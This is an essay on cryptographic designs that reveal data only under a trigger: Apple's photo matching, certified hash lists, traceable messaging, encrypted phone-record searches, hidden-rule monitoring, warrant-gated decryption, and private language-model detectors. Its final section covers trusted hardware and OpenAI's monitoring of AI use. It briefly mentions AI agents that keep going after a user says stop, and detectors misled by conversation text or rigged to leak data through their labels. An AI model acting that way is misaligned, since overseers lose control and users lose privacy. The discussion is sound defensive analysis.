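Apple matched 100 million harmless photos against the real list and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a higher rate of one in a million. In a library of 10,000 photos, the expected number of false matches is $\lambda = 10{,}000 \times 10^{-6} = 0.01$. If false matches are independent, the chance of at least $k$ of them is roughly $\lambda^k / k!$.

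| Matches needed to open anything | Chance of wrongly flagging a library of 10,000 photos | Wrongly flagged accounts per billion such libraries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 6 million | 165 |
| 5 | 1 in 1.2 trillion | Almost certainly none |
| 30 | About 4 in $10^{93}$ | None |

Apple wanted the risk of wrongly flagging any account to be below one in a trillion. For this library, a threshold of five matches would have been enough. Apple chose 30 because it assumed that every library was bigger than the largest one it stored. A fuller version of the same calculation shows that 30 meets the target for libraries of up to nearly six million photos. But at that threshold, the system would never report somebody with 20 listed images.

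The calculation's weak point is its assumption that photos match the list independently. Apple says that visually similar images get the same hash, and the protocol counts two photos with the same hash separately if they are separate files. Someone who holds down the shutter button can easily take 30 almost identical pictures, and if their shared hash matched the list, all 30 would match. The chance of that is about one in a million for each burst, which is far higher than the figure in the table. The other perceptual hash would probably reject the pictures before a reviewer saw them, so that check matters more than one would expect from the one-in-a-trillion figure. A threshold also offers much less protection against someone who deliberately makes harmless pictures that match.

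### What the phone's owner cannot check

Apple published a favourable review by Pinkas (2021), a pioneer of private set intersection, titled *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System*. Pinkas confirmed the security proofs and wrote that the protocol itself was about as likely to produce a false match as an attacker was to guess an encryption key. In practice, false matches would come from NeuralHash giving two different pictures the same number, not from the cryptography that compares the numbers.

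But the phone's owner still cannot tell what is on the list, because in Apple's table the hash of a protest leaflet looks like any other point. Apple relied mainly on procedures to deal with this. The rule about two governments was meant to stop one country from adding pictures. Apple would also publish a single hash of the whole table, much as Levy and Robinson later proposed. Auditors could check that Apple had built the table only from hashes that the organisations shared. If a harmless picture got onto the list anyway, Apple's reviewers would see that it was harmless and not report it.

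These measures protect well against one corrupt supplier, but less well against a government that can give Apple secret orders, because the reviewers work for Apple. Bhowmick and colleagues also acknowledge that a dishonest server could put extra hashes in the table's spare cells. They note that a third party who knew both the list and the table could certify that the server had not done so, but Apple left the matter to measures outside the protocol.

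### Certifying a list without publishing it

In 2023 Bartusek, Garg and colleagues showed in *End-to-End Secure Messaging with Traceability Only for Illegal Content* that the spare cells also left a gap in Apple's security proof. The proof was supposed to limit how many hashes a dishonest server could search for, but it works only if that limit is at least as large as the whole table. With a list of one million hashes in a table of 1.2 million cells, the provider could fill the other 200,000 cells with hashes of its own choice and phones would still accept the table. The server still couldn't open vouchers for photos that match nothing in the table, but it could search for more hashes than the official size of the list suggests.

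Bartusek and colleagues close the gap with a zero-knowledge proof. An honest provider picks a random number $r$ for each spare cell and stores $rG$ there. It then proves that it knows $r$ for each of at least 200,000 cells, without revealing which ones. A cell whose $r$ the provider knows is useless for finding a picture. To match a picture $x$, the cell would have to equal $\alpha H(x)$, so $H(x)$ would equal $(r/\alpha)G$. The provider would then know the number that multiplies $G$ to give $H(x)$, which cryptographers believe is impossible to find in practice.

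This limits only the number of entries, so a provider could still fill a million cells with political memes. Bartusek and colleagues therefore add a certifier, such as the US clearing house, which supplies the list. The provider builds the table and sends it to the certifier with, for each cell, a proof that it contains either an approved hash or nothing useful. If all the proofs are correct, the certifier signs the table. Each phone rejects any table without a valid signature, which shows the owner who approved the list without revealing what is on it.

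They call the result set pre-constrained encryption. The list is built into the public key, and anybody can use that key to encrypt a message under a chosen item, such as a photo's hash. The provider can decrypt the message only if the item is on the list. (Other forms of pre-constrained encryption allow more complicated rules.)

The guarantee fails if the provider and the certifier are both corrupt when they set up the keys. They could sign a list of protest leaflets, and every phone would accept it. If several certifiers share the job and phones accept only hashes that appear on all their lists, an attacker would have to corrupt every certifier as well as the provider. That is an improvement on trusting Apple's internal procedures, provided that the certifiers answer to different governments. But the simplest way to add newly discovered images is to repeat the setup and send every phone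 a new table, so each update gives an attacker another opportunity.

A signature also shows only that the certifier approved an entry, not that the image is illegal. Bartusek and colleagues accept that they have moved trust from the messaging provider to the certifier. They regard this as progress because the provider no longer decides what counts as illegal content.

### Tracing who sent a listed message

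Bartusek and colleagues designed their encryption to trace illegal images on end-to-end encrypted messaging services, a different task from Apple's. When a recipient reports an illegal image that people have forwarded many times, the provider wants to know who sent it first. The provider should not be able to identify the source of anything else. For example, if a whistleblower's document reaches someone who works with the provider, the whistleblower should stay anonymous.

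An ordinary group signature only partly solves this problem. All users register as members of a group and sign every message they send. Anyone can verify that some member signed a message, but only the group's manager can find out which one. If the provider is the manager, it can identify the source of any message that a recipient shows it, including the whistleblower's.

In the new version, the sender's phone uses set pre-constrained encryption to encrypt the sender's identity under the message. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted identity belongs to a registered user who knows the matching secret. The recipient's app discards any message without a valid proof, so an offender cannot leave the signature out. When a recipient reports a message, the provider can decrypt the sender's identity only if the message is on the list. The provider does not know users' secrets, so it cannot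 forge a signature to frame a user.

The trigger requires a message to be on the list and a recipient to report it. If nobody reports anything, the provider learns nothing about the messages. This removes much of the objection to automatic scanning, but offenders who trade images willingly go undetected.

Users would also lose the deniability that services such as Signal now give them. Scheffler and Mayer use this term to mean that nobody, including the recipient, can prove cryptographically that a particular person sent a particular message. Bartusek and colleagues give this up deliberately, because the provider must be able to convince the police that it has identified the right person. This protects innocent users against forged accusations, but it also makes every signed message lasting evidence about its sender for anyone able to open the signature.

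The overhead is modest for pictures. In a talk about the paper, Bartusek and colleagues said that signing takes about 10 milliseconds and checking a signature takes about 40. A signature is 3.5 kilobytes, which adds less than 1% to a typical image of 400 kilobytes, and the extra computation adds about 15% to the delivery time. The relative overhead would be greater for short text messages, because the signature would be several times larger than the message.

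The scheme has no equivalent of Apple's 30-photo threshold, so one false match is enough to identify a sender if the recipient reports the picture. A real list would contain perceptual hashes, which are prone to error. Bartusek and colleagues write that a threshold is easy to add to the encryption but harder to add to the signatures without slowing them down. In the talk, they said they did not think any proposal was safe to deploy yet, and warned that a system can meet a definition of security that is the wrong one.

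### Why every phone needs a copy of the list

In both designs, each phone must store the whole disguised table, although it looks at only two cells for each photo. Wang, Xiang and colleagues calculate in *Abuse Resistant Traceability with Minimal Trust for Encrypted Messaging Systems* that a list of 10 million entries would take up 320 megabytes. That is tolerable on a new phone but a burden on a cheap one. Each phone also needs a new copy whenever the list changes.

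Bartusek and colleagues asked whether the key could be much shorter than the list. They found that known techniques could shorten it, but these either made decryption slow or let the provider see the hashes of files not on the list, and all were impractical. They also proved that a scheme with none of these drawbacks would yield doubly efficient private information retrieval, which cryptographers did not then know how to build from standard assumptions.

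Private information retrieval lets someone read an entry in a database without the server learning which entry they read. In the simplest methods, the server must read the entire database for every query, because skipping an entry would show that the reader did not want it. In the doubly efficient version, the server prepares the database once and can then answer each query with much less work than reading it all.

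Lin, Mook and Wichs constructed such a system in *Doubly Efficient Private Information Retrieval and Fully Homomorphic RAM Computation* (2022), which they presented at a leading theory conference in 2023. Its security depends on Ring-LWE, a standard assumption that certain algebra problems are hard to solve. The server can prepare the database without a trusted party. After that, according to Ding, Malavolta and Zhang, the server's work on each query grows only with a power of the logarithm of the database's size, so doubling the database adds very little work.

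This removed the reason to think a short key was out of reach, but it did not provide one. Bartusek and colleagues had proved that an ideal list scheme would yield doubly efficient retrieval, but had not proved the converse. Later work on related kinds of encryption, under similar assumptions, suggests that an ideal list scheme is possible in principle. A practical scheme is further away. Okada, Player and colleagues describe Lin, Mook and Wichs's original proposal as purely theoretical, and Wang and colleagues' recent design still puts the full table on every phone.

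### When the list-maker is dishonest

A list fixed in advance also misses harmful content that is identified later. In Bartusek and colleagues' scheme, the phone encrypts the sender's identity against the list as it stands when the sender writes the message. If a child-safety group adds an image a week later, the provider cannot trace copies already sent. Wang and colleagues point out that most harmful messages are added to a list only after they have begun to spread.

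*Mild Asymmetric Message Franking* (2024) proposes a scheme that can trace illegal messages retrospectively while keeping the senders of other messages anonymous. ("Franking" lets recipients report abusive messages with proof of who sent them.) Tracing old messages makes the list more useful to the police, but also more dangerous if misused. A government that bans a protest leaflet could use a retrospective list to identify people who shared it before the ban, which it couldn't do with a list that applies only to future messages.

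The scheme that Wang and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026 also checks messages against the latest list. They try to limit the danger by dividing the power to trace among separate organisations. A *regulator* keeps the list, and a *moderator* reviews the regulator's decisions. The messaging *platform* learns the sender's identity only once enough recipients have reported the message, it has been found on the regulator's list, and the moderator has agreed that it is harmful.

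Each message carries the sender's identity in encrypted form, multiplied by three masks. The regulator, the moderator and the platform can each remove only their own mask, and the regulator and moderator must prove that they did so correctly, which stops them from substituting an innocent person's identity. Reports use threshold secret sharing, in which each recipient's phone computes the same curve from data attached to the message and sends the platform one point on it. The platform cannot pass the case to the regulator until it has enough points. A tag unique to each combination of user and message stops one person from reporting the same message repeatedly, without revealing their identity.

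The moderator sees only messages that have passed the other two tests, never the list itself. This avoids auditing the whole list in advance, which would require showing large numbers of abuse images to more people. A regulator could still secretly add a protest leaflet to the list, but an honest moderator would see it and stop the process before anybody learned who had sent it. Apple's reviewers had a similar role, but they worked for the company that ran the system.

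When Wang and colleagues added their software to Signal's, the average message took 80.4 milliseconds to arrive instead of 77.9, so speed is not much of an objection to this kind of tracing. On their computers, the cryptography for sending and receiving a message took about 1.3 milliseconds, compared with 13.5 for Bartusek and colleagues' scheme.

They claim that the system resists abuse if any one of four parties (the regulator, the moderator, the platform or the recipients) is honest, even if the other three conspire. This is a strong guarantee with respect to the three organisations, since any one of them can refuse to remove its mask. But a government that controlled all three could order them to cooperate, and the sender would then depend on the recipients' honesty.

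The recipients are a much weaker safeguard than claimed, because they count as one party. An honest recipient sends the platform only one point on the curve, but a dishonest one can hand over all the data attached to the message, which makes the threshold irrelevant. If a leaflet goes to a group of 200 people and one of them is an informer, the three organisations can together identify its author. The threshold also offers little protection from a platform that creates fake accounts to file reports, a weakness that Wang and colleagues acknowledge in every scheme of this kind.

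Tracing can also identify someone who did not create the content. If a person copies a message and sends it as new instead of forwarding it, the system labels that person as the originator. Wang and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because a messaging service can determine who first sent a file through it but not who made the file. They conclude that any deployment would also need clear laws and independent oversight.

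## Triggers that are rules, warrants or judgements

Matching files against a secret list finds only what somebody has already catalogued, and most dangerous activity isn't on any list. The police may want to identify a phone that was near several crimes, a regulator may want to know when a bank breaks a rule about payments, and a child-safety team may want to find messages that read like grooming. Cryptographers have designed ways to enforce triggers like these while hiding everything else. Ordinary servers can find the phone this way in a few minutes, but having a modern language model judge everybody's messages would still take far too much computation.

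### Finding one phone among 150,000

In the High Country Bandits case, the FBI was looking for people who had robbed three banks. It obtained records of the phones that had been near each bank at the time of the robbery, about 150,000 in total, and found that only one had been near all three. The FBI arrested that phone's owner, who turned out to be one of the robbers. It had also collected the numbers of nearly 150,000 innocent people, and outsiders do not know whether it kept the numbers, passed them on or investigated any of the people.

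Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, designed a search that would find the same phone without revealing the others. The phone records are stored encrypted. Several government agencies each hold a key, and nobody can read a record unless all the agencies cooperate.

The search uses two kinds of encryption. The store uses ElGamal encryption, which mixes in a new random number each time, so the same phone number looks different in every record. This prevents both thieves and the police from telling that two records belong to one phone. Pohlig-Hellman encryption always turns the same phone number into the same code, so encrypted records can be compared. Layers of the two kinds can be added and removed in any order. Each agency in turn removes its own ElGamal layer from every record and adds a Pohlig-Hellman layer with a temporary key. The other agencies'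 layers keep the numbers hidden throughout.

A Pohlig-Hellman encryption layer raises a number to a secret power and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime. Suppose the prime is 23 and three agencies have the secret powers 3, 5 and 7. Their layers turn the phone number 2 into 8, then 16, then 18, and the phone number 3 into 4, then 12, then 16. If 18 appears in the records from all three banks and 16 in only one, the agencies together decrypt only 18.

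The agencies can see how many codes match before that last step. There might be far more matches than expected if, for example, the three banks were on the same commuter route. In that case, any agency can delete its temporary key so that nobody can decrypt the matches.

The original program took 116.2 minutes to process 150,000 records on three computers. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) reports that using better machines and processing many records at once reduced this to 10.5 minutes. Even the slower time would hardly delay an investigation that takes days.

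The 2016 paper also covers searches of a suspect's contacts. If the average person phones 30 others, about $30^3 = 27{,}000$ people are within three calls of the suspect. Most of them have nothing to do with the crime. A suspect who orders from the most popular pizza place in town is two calls away from all its other customers. The protocol takes under two minutes to collect these numbers from the phone companies in encrypted form. The agencies can then compare them with other encrypted sets, such as the phones near a crime, and decrypt only the overlap.

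All this depends on the agencies being independent, because together they can decrypt the whole store. They also choose which records to compare, and the same method could find everyone who attended three protests as well as it finds bank robbers. Segal and colleagues respond with the legal principle that any procedure using private information about people who are not suspects must be public and unclassified, although the details of a particular investigation can stay secret. They also limit their proposal to records that companies already hold, and do not support giving the police a way into encrypted phones.

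The tax-fraud protocol that Garfinkel mentioned in his 2018 talk also compares records from different owners. Suppose one company reports selling goods for €10,000, and its customer reports buying them for €12,000 to reclaim too much value-added tax. Each company splits its figure into random pieces and sends one piece to each of several computers. The computers subtract the pieces they hold, and the tax office learns only that the reports disagree. Estonia ran a trial of the system in 2015. The trigger suits the purpose well because a mismatch shows that at least one report is wrong, whereas a phone's presence near three banks may be a coincidence.

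### Rules with a memory

A search like the FBI's happens once, but a regulator may want to monitor a bank every day and receive information only when the bank breaks a rule. *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini, 2025) presents two protocols for this, one in which both sides know the rule and one in which only the monitor does.

Suppose the rule is that a bank may not make unusually large transfers on two days in a row. The bank picks two random strings, called labels, for each fact the rule uses, one for "yes" and one for "no". It then prepares four encrypted boxes:

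| Large transfer yesterday | Large transfer today | What the box contains |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | "No alarm" |
| No | Yes | "No alarm" |
| Yes | No | "No alarm" |
| Yes | Yes | "Alarm" |

The regulator needs two labels to open a box, one for yesterday and one for today. The bank shuffles the boxes and sends them to the regulator, along with the label for what happened today. The regulator already has a label for yesterday, so it can open exactly one box, which shows whether there is an alarm. If there isn't, the regulator cannot tell which of the other three rows applies, because the labels look random. It gets the label it will need tomorrow from another set of boxes.

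The boxes are garbled circuits, a technique that the cryptographer Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s for calculations that happen once. Henzinger and colleagues adapted it by carrying labels over from one day to the next, so that the regulator's side can store information between days without being able to read it. After the setup, the bank sends one message a day.

A monitor might hide the rule to stop people from gaming it. Henzinger and colleagues cite Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust where financial targets led to the neglect of patients. Hiding the rule is difficult because the hospital has to prepare the boxes without knowing how the parts of the rule fit together.

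The monitor therefore builds the rule entirely from one type of logic gate and hides how the gates are connected. It gives each gate's output a random starting number $g$. For each place where that output feeds into another gate, it picks a secret power $t$ and sends the hospital $g^t$ as well as $g$. The hospital makes its labels by raising all these numbers to a secret power $\alpha$, with one value of $\alpha$ for "yes" and another for "no". When the monitor opens a box and finds $g^\alpha$, it raises this to the power $t$ and gets the label for the next gate, because $(g^\alpha)^t = (g^t)^\alpha$.

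Again taking remainders after division by 23, let $g = 2$, $t = 3$ and $\alpha = 5$. The hospital receives 2 and 8 and raises each to the power $\alpha$, which gives 9 and 16. The monitor finds 9 in a box and computes $9^3 = 729$, which leaves the remainder 16, so it can open the next box. The hospital cannot tell which output the 8 came from, because 8 is also a power of every other starting number. It learns only how many gates the rule has.

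On a personal computer, the hidden-rule protocol took between 0.23 and 0.30 seconds per event for rules with 89 to 146 gates, including one about blood glucose. A rule with 7,127 gates took 18.94 seconds. That rule only counts two types of employee passing through ten doors and raises an alarm if one type outnumbers the other. The largest rule Henzinger and colleagues tested had 42,145 gates. The time depends mainly on the size of the rule, so the protocol can use a small rule to monitor a system that produces a lot of irrelevant data.

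These timings use 1,024-bit numbers, and US standards have required at least 2,048 bits for more than a decade. The running time grows faster than the length of the numbers, so a secure version would be considerably slower.

Karimi and colleagues avoid most of this arithmetic by splitting the monitor among three computers, each of which gets one random piece of the data. Their system took 0.07 seconds per step for the ten-door rule and 0.18 seconds for a thousand doors. A rule about a thousand software locks took 1.27 seconds because it is mostly yes-or-no logic, which requires more messages between the computers than addition does. If the same ministry ran two of the three computers, it could pool their data, and the bank would have little protection. All three computers also know the rule, although the bank does not.

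Both systems assume that everyone follows the protocol, so a bank that entered false figures could escape detection. Henzinger and colleagues suggest accepting a weaker guarantee, under which the monitor catches each act of cheating with some probability. If that probability were 10%, a bank that cheated every day for a month would have about a 96% chance of being caught. The monitor would still catch only departures from the protocol, and would need other evidence to discover that the figures were false.

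Hiding the rule also causes a problem for the monitored party. The monitor learns one bit per round and decides what that bit means. A dishonest regulator could write a rule that reports the first binary digit of an account number on Monday, the second on Tuesday, and so on. A ten-digit account number fits in 34 bits, so the regulator would have all of it after 34 rounds without breaking the protocol. Karimi and colleagues' version limits this by stopping at the first violation. Without that limit, someone the bank trusts would have to inspect the rule before monitoring began.

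### Messages that open only under a published warrant

The condition for release can also be a judge's decision. In 2021, Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer asked in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* whether cryptography could make encrypted messages readable under a warrant without creating a master key that police could misuse or thieves could steal.

In this design, a judge approves a warrant, and the police must then activate it by posting to a public ledger, a record that anyone can read and nobody can alter. The post includes a proof that the warrant obeys a general policy, such as a limit on the number of people under surveillance, and any details the public is entitled to know, which might be only the type of crime. The ledger holds no secret keys that could be stolen. Someone who stole the police's keys would still have to activate a warrant before reading anything, and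 the public would see the activation. A corrupt judge working with corrupt police could approve a bad warrant, but they could not use it secretly or exceed the policy.

The system works fairly naturally for messages that people send after the police activate the warrant. Along with the public information, the police post the warrant itself in encrypted form. Each sender's phone downloads the latest post and encrypts every message twice, once for the recipient and once for the police. The police copy uses a form of secure computation that needs only one message from the sender. It lets the police learn the result of

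$$m \wedge \theta(\text{meta}, w),$$

where $m$ is the message, $w$ is the warrant, and $\theta$ is 1 if the warrant covers the message's metadata, such as its recipient, and 0 if it does not. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", applied to every bit of the message. If the message is 1011 and the warrant covers it, the police get 1011. If the warrant does not cover it, they get 0000, as they would for any other message. The sender does not find out whether the warrant applied.

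Old messages are much harder to unlock. After an attack, the police usually want to know what the attackers wrote beforehand, when there was no warrant for their phones to build into the encryption. A stored master key would unlock those messages, but it could also open everybody else's without leaving a trace.

The alternative is to encrypt each message so that the key is a mathematical proof that a judge signed a warrant covering the message and that the warrant is on the public ledger. Cryptographers call this witness encryption. A simpler example is a message that anyone who knows the solution to a particular sudoku can read. Green and colleagues need an extractable version, in which anyone able to decrypt the message must know a solution. They consider a fully general version unlikely to exist. They also prove that any system giving accountable access to past messages would yield extractable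 witness encryption for a related set of statements. That set might turn out to be an easy special case, but a cleverer design alone cannot avoid the problem.

The result weakens the police's case for access to old messages more than their case for wiretapping future ones. Other researchers have proposed making each decryption so expensive that nobody could afford mass surveillance, but Green and colleagues doubt that police would accept such a barrier to legitimate investigations.

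They do not propose deploying their system, and leave open whether anyone should. For each message, every user would have to send a copy that the police might be able to read, and determined criminals could encrypt their text with another program first.

### A master key that obeys a rule

*Pre-Constrained Encryption* (Ananth, Jain and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to rules more complicated than a list of images. The authority builds a constraint $C$ into its master key during setup. Given an encrypted message $x$, it can compute $f(x)$ only for functions $f$ where $C(f) = 1$. An email company could learn whether a message was spam and nothing else about it, without publishing its spam filter. The police could search the chats of people on a no-fly list for certain words. Users would keep a second copy of their data under normal encryption, since the constrained key cannot open everything.

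The difficulty depends on how complicated the constraint is. For exact matches, such as a named person or a keyword, Ananth and colleagues build a scheme from learning with errors, a well-studied problem of solving equations that contain small random errors. Allowing full decryption under more complicated conditions requires witness encryption. Allowing arbitrary calculations on the data requires indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can tell which of them produced the scrambled version.

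Ananth and colleagues prove that the most general scheme requires obfuscation. Suppose somebody encrypts a program $P$ as if it were a message, and gives out a master key that permits every function of the form "run the program on input $y$". Anyone with the key can then find $P(y)$ for any $y$, but can learn nothing else about $P$. The encrypted program and the key together are therefore an obfuscated copy of $P$. Better engineering of the general scheme would have to include better obfuscation.

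The scheme can also hide the constraint from users, which an email company would want for its spam filter. If the authority is dishonest, the definition guarantees only that the key obeys some constraint from a permitted family. If that family includes every possible list of 10,000 names, the authority could replace suspected terrorists with journalists and the guarantee would still hold. To prevent this, someone would have to certify the constraint, as in Bartusek and colleagues' scheme for lists of images.

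### A language model as the trigger

Suppose the trigger is a high score from a language model that estimates how likely a message is to be grooming. The permitted function would run the model and output the message if the score was high enough, and nothing otherwise. Pre-constrained encryption could enforce this in principle, but known obfuscation methods are far too slow for a program with billions of parameters.

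A more practical approach is to split each message into two random pieces and send them to two servers whose owners have promised not to collude. The servers run the model together without seeing the text. Additions are cheap, while steps that involve comparing numbers or following a curve are expensive. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, speed up these expensive steps. Using one powerful graphics processor for each side, they measured the following costs for a text of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 English words:

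| Model | Time | Data exchanged by the servers | Single-use keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1.1 seconds | 0.9 GB | 13.7 GB |
| GPT-2 | 1.1 seconds | 0.8 GB | 11.9 GB |
| GPT-Neo | 5.1 seconds | 3.9 GB | 65.7 GB |

All three models are several years old and tiny compared with the best current ones. The keys contain random material that the servers need for one text and then have to throw away. Making the keys took another 1.0 to 4.4 seconds.

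If a messaging service carried a billion such texts a day, checking each with BERT-base would keep about 13,000 pairs of processors busy around the clock, with each pair handling one text at a time. A large company could afford that, but each day the servers would also exchange about 0.9 billion gigabytes and use up nearly 14 billion gigabytes of keys. With BERT-base, a text four times as long took almost five times as long to process and required seven times as much communication.

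The method also slows down when the servers are far apart, as those of two independent organisations might well be. BERT-large, a bigger version of the same model, took 3.0 seconds in the laboratory, but Ma and colleagues estimate that it would take 23.4 seconds over a long-distance network. BERT-tiny, a very small model, needed only 0.04 seconds and 0.27 GB of keys, but it would probably misjudge more messages. The method is therefore more plausible for checking a limited number of sensitive documents than for scanning everybody's chats.

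The measurements also assume that both servers follow the protocol, that somebody trustworthy makes the keys, and that the model is public. A public model would help users check what the detector looks for, but offenders could also test their messages on their own copy. Ma and colleagues point out that more efficient private computation would make misuse harder to detect, because people could use powerful AI models without the provider seeing their requests. They suggest limiting who can use such a service and how often, and checking the model's answers where the service reveals them. For now, using a large model as a detector takes less computation if it runs on readable data inside protected hardware.

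### How long the cryptography will last

A large quantum computer could quickly solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is to work out the secret power from a number and the result of raising it to that power. Several of these designs depend on that problem being hard:

| Design | What it relies on | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Segal and colleagues' phone search | Discrete logarithms | Breaks it |
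| Henzinger and colleagues, hidden rule | Discrete logarithms | Breaks it |
| Henzinger and colleagues, open rule | Mostly ordinary secret-key encryption | Breaks one setup step, which has known replacements |
| Karimi and colleagues' split monitor | Random pieces, with no unproven mathematics | None on the pieces themselves |
| Ananth and colleagues, exact matches | Learning with errors | Probably none on the basic scheme |
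| Ma and colleagues' private language models | Mostly ordinary secret-key methods | Probably none, with long enough keys |

Apple's photo-matching design would also fail, because it relies on the elliptic-curve version of the same problem. Whether Green and colleagues' warrant system would fail depends on which tools its builders chose.

The split monitor depends on the security of the connections that carry its pieces. In Karimi and colleagues' tests, the pieces travelled between computers over ordinary encrypted internet connections. An eavesdropper who recorded all three pieces could wait for a quantum computer, decrypt the recordings and put the pieces together. Ananth and colleagues' protection against a dishonest authority has a similar weakness, because its proofs rely on a kind of elliptic-curve mathematics that quantum computers would break.

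Anyone who copies encrypted data now can wait years for a way to decrypt it, so designs that keep a large store of data carry the most risk. A thief with a copy of Segal and colleagues' encrypted phone records could eventually find out where millions of people had been. A monitor that discards each day's data leaves much less to steal, unless someone has been recording the traffic.

The threat may arrive before quantum computers do. On 5 December 2026, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so readers cannot tell whether the discrete logarithm problem is affected. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the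 public and did not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers. None of those standards depends on discrete logarithms. Some rely on relatives of learning with errors, which is mildly encouraging for Ananth and colleagues' simpler schemes, although those schemes use such problems in more elaborate ways than the standards do.

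## Protected hardware and the monitoring of AI use

An AI company can run its detector on readable data inside a trusted execution environment, which avoids most of the extra computation needed to work on encrypted data. The chip prevents the company that owns the machine from reading the data, and the software inside controls what information is released. Customers have to trust the chip's maker and whoever checked the software. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a way to monitor business customers without having staff read their conversations. Both methods relied on who would hold the storage and the keys. Neither announcement mentioned protected hardware, although OpenAI has since begun testing it for running its models.

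### How the chip keeps its owner out

On an ordinary server, the operator's software can read the memory of every program on the machine. In a trusted execution environment, the processor encrypts the protected program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, and it blocks the operator's software from reading or changing that memory. An operator who copies the memory gets data that look random.

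Recent server processors from Intel and AMD can protect a whole virtual machine, which is an operating system and everything running on it. Large AI models also need graphics processors, and Nvidia's H100 has a protected mode. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that the virtual machine typically checks the graphics processor and then extends the protected area to include it.

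The user also needs to know what software the protected machine is running. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software and settings it loads. Changing one line of the program changes the measurement. The chip signs the measurement with a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer. The user's device then checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

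jer and extro (2026), in *confidential processing*, describe these checks in a small commercial service. Their company, sol pbc, makes journal software with an AI model that organises what the user writes. If a user's computer is too old to run the model, the company runs it on protected hardware in Microsoft's cloud. Before the software sends any text, or even a login credential, it checks AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh signed statement of what the machine loaded at startup, and evidence from the graphics processor that leads back to Nvidia. It also rejects any processor whose firmware, the chip's built-in software, is older than a set minimum. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

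The statement has to be fresh, because otherwise an operator could present one made before it changed the software. The device also has to tie its encrypted connection to the machine it checked, or the operator could show evidence from an unmodified machine and receive the text on a different one.

Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is harmless. Shiina and colleagues point out that a program in a protected machine can still open network connections and write to outside disks. A program that sent every prompt to the police would pass attestation as long as it was the program the user's device expected. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* describes attestation as one part of a system that also needs "other mechanisms and processes". Meta adds that the hardware stops unauthorised people from altering the code. Authorised people still can, so users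 have to find out who they are and what they have changed.

### One request, from prompt to alert

Suppose a thief has stolen a bank engineer's login and is using the bank's account with an AI company to prepare a break-in. A system that used protected hardware throughout could handle the thief's requests as follows.

1. The bank's software asks the AI company's server for signed evidence and compares the measurement with the version that the bank's auditors approved.
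2. If they match, the bank's software opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. The company's other servers pass the prompt along but cannot read it.
3. The main AI model reads the prompt, a question about a weakness in some software, and writes an answer.
4. A detector, which may be a second model, reads both. The question looks like routine security work, so the detector raises no alert.
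5. The protected software encrypts the exchange and stores it outside, because its own memory is temporary. Only software with an approved measurement can get the key. Otherwise, the operator could open the records with a different program.
6. Two days later, the thief asks what the bank's security tools can detect. The detector retrieves the earlier exchange and reads the two together. This time they meet the trigger, and the system releases a label such as "cyberattack, high severity".

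The label has to come from a fixed list. If the detector could write its alert freely, the alert might include part of the conversation, because someone designed it that way or because text in the conversation misled the detector.

Even if a detector can output only labels from a fixed list, a dishonest designer could use the labels as a code, much as a regulator with a hidden rule could spell out an account number in one-bit alarms. With 16 categories and four levels of severity, there are 64 possible labels, so each carries at most six bits, and a thousand labels could encode about 750 characters of text. An honestly designed detector would reveal far less, since nearly every check would find nothing. But a customer who sees only that the labels come from an approved list cannot tell which kind of detector is running.

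### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026 and followed it with a white paper, *Private Safety Processing Overview*, dated 22 September. OpenAI already ran automated checks for customers with zero data retention, but each check covered a single interaction. The new system compares related interactions to find attacks spread over several sessions. OpenAI also wants it to catch AI agents that exceed their authority, for example by continuing after a user tells them to stop. Such an alert concerns OpenAI's own product, and the customer has a good reason to share the evidence.

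OpenAI's preview did not explain how the system would decide which interactions were related. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, as saying that a system cannot detect behaviour over time without remembering something over time. "Zero retention" therefore means that OpenAI does not keep readable conversations, though the customer may have to keep them.

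OpenAI's terms for developers now describe three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Where the content stays | When OpenAI's staff may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | If the customer shares it |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | In encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | If the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if a detector has flagged it | After a flag for a possible breach of OpenAI's policies or the customer's agreement |

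Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero retention, and those who choose the first arrangement must set up their own storage. OpenAI may replace a particular customer's zero retention with one of the other two arrangements for particular models, if it gives advance written notice. OpenAI limits Safety Retention to cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

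This somewhat supports the argument for keeping content. OpenAI's standard design gives the company only a label, but OpenAI has kept a way for employees to read what the detector flags in its most worrying cases. A customer who adopts label-only monitoring may later have to accept human review or stop using the model.

OpenAI also promises less in the terms for Private Retention than it did in the preview. In August it said that customers would control the keys to any content stored on its infrastructure, and that its staff would have no copy. The terms describe the logs as encrypted but do not repeat that promise, and they refer readers to an appendix of the white paper. They also allow human review where the law requires it. OpenAI may have only child abuse images in mind, but the wording is broader, and a company that cannot decrypt a log could not review it even under a court order.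 OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review, so some conversations are stored without having been flagged.

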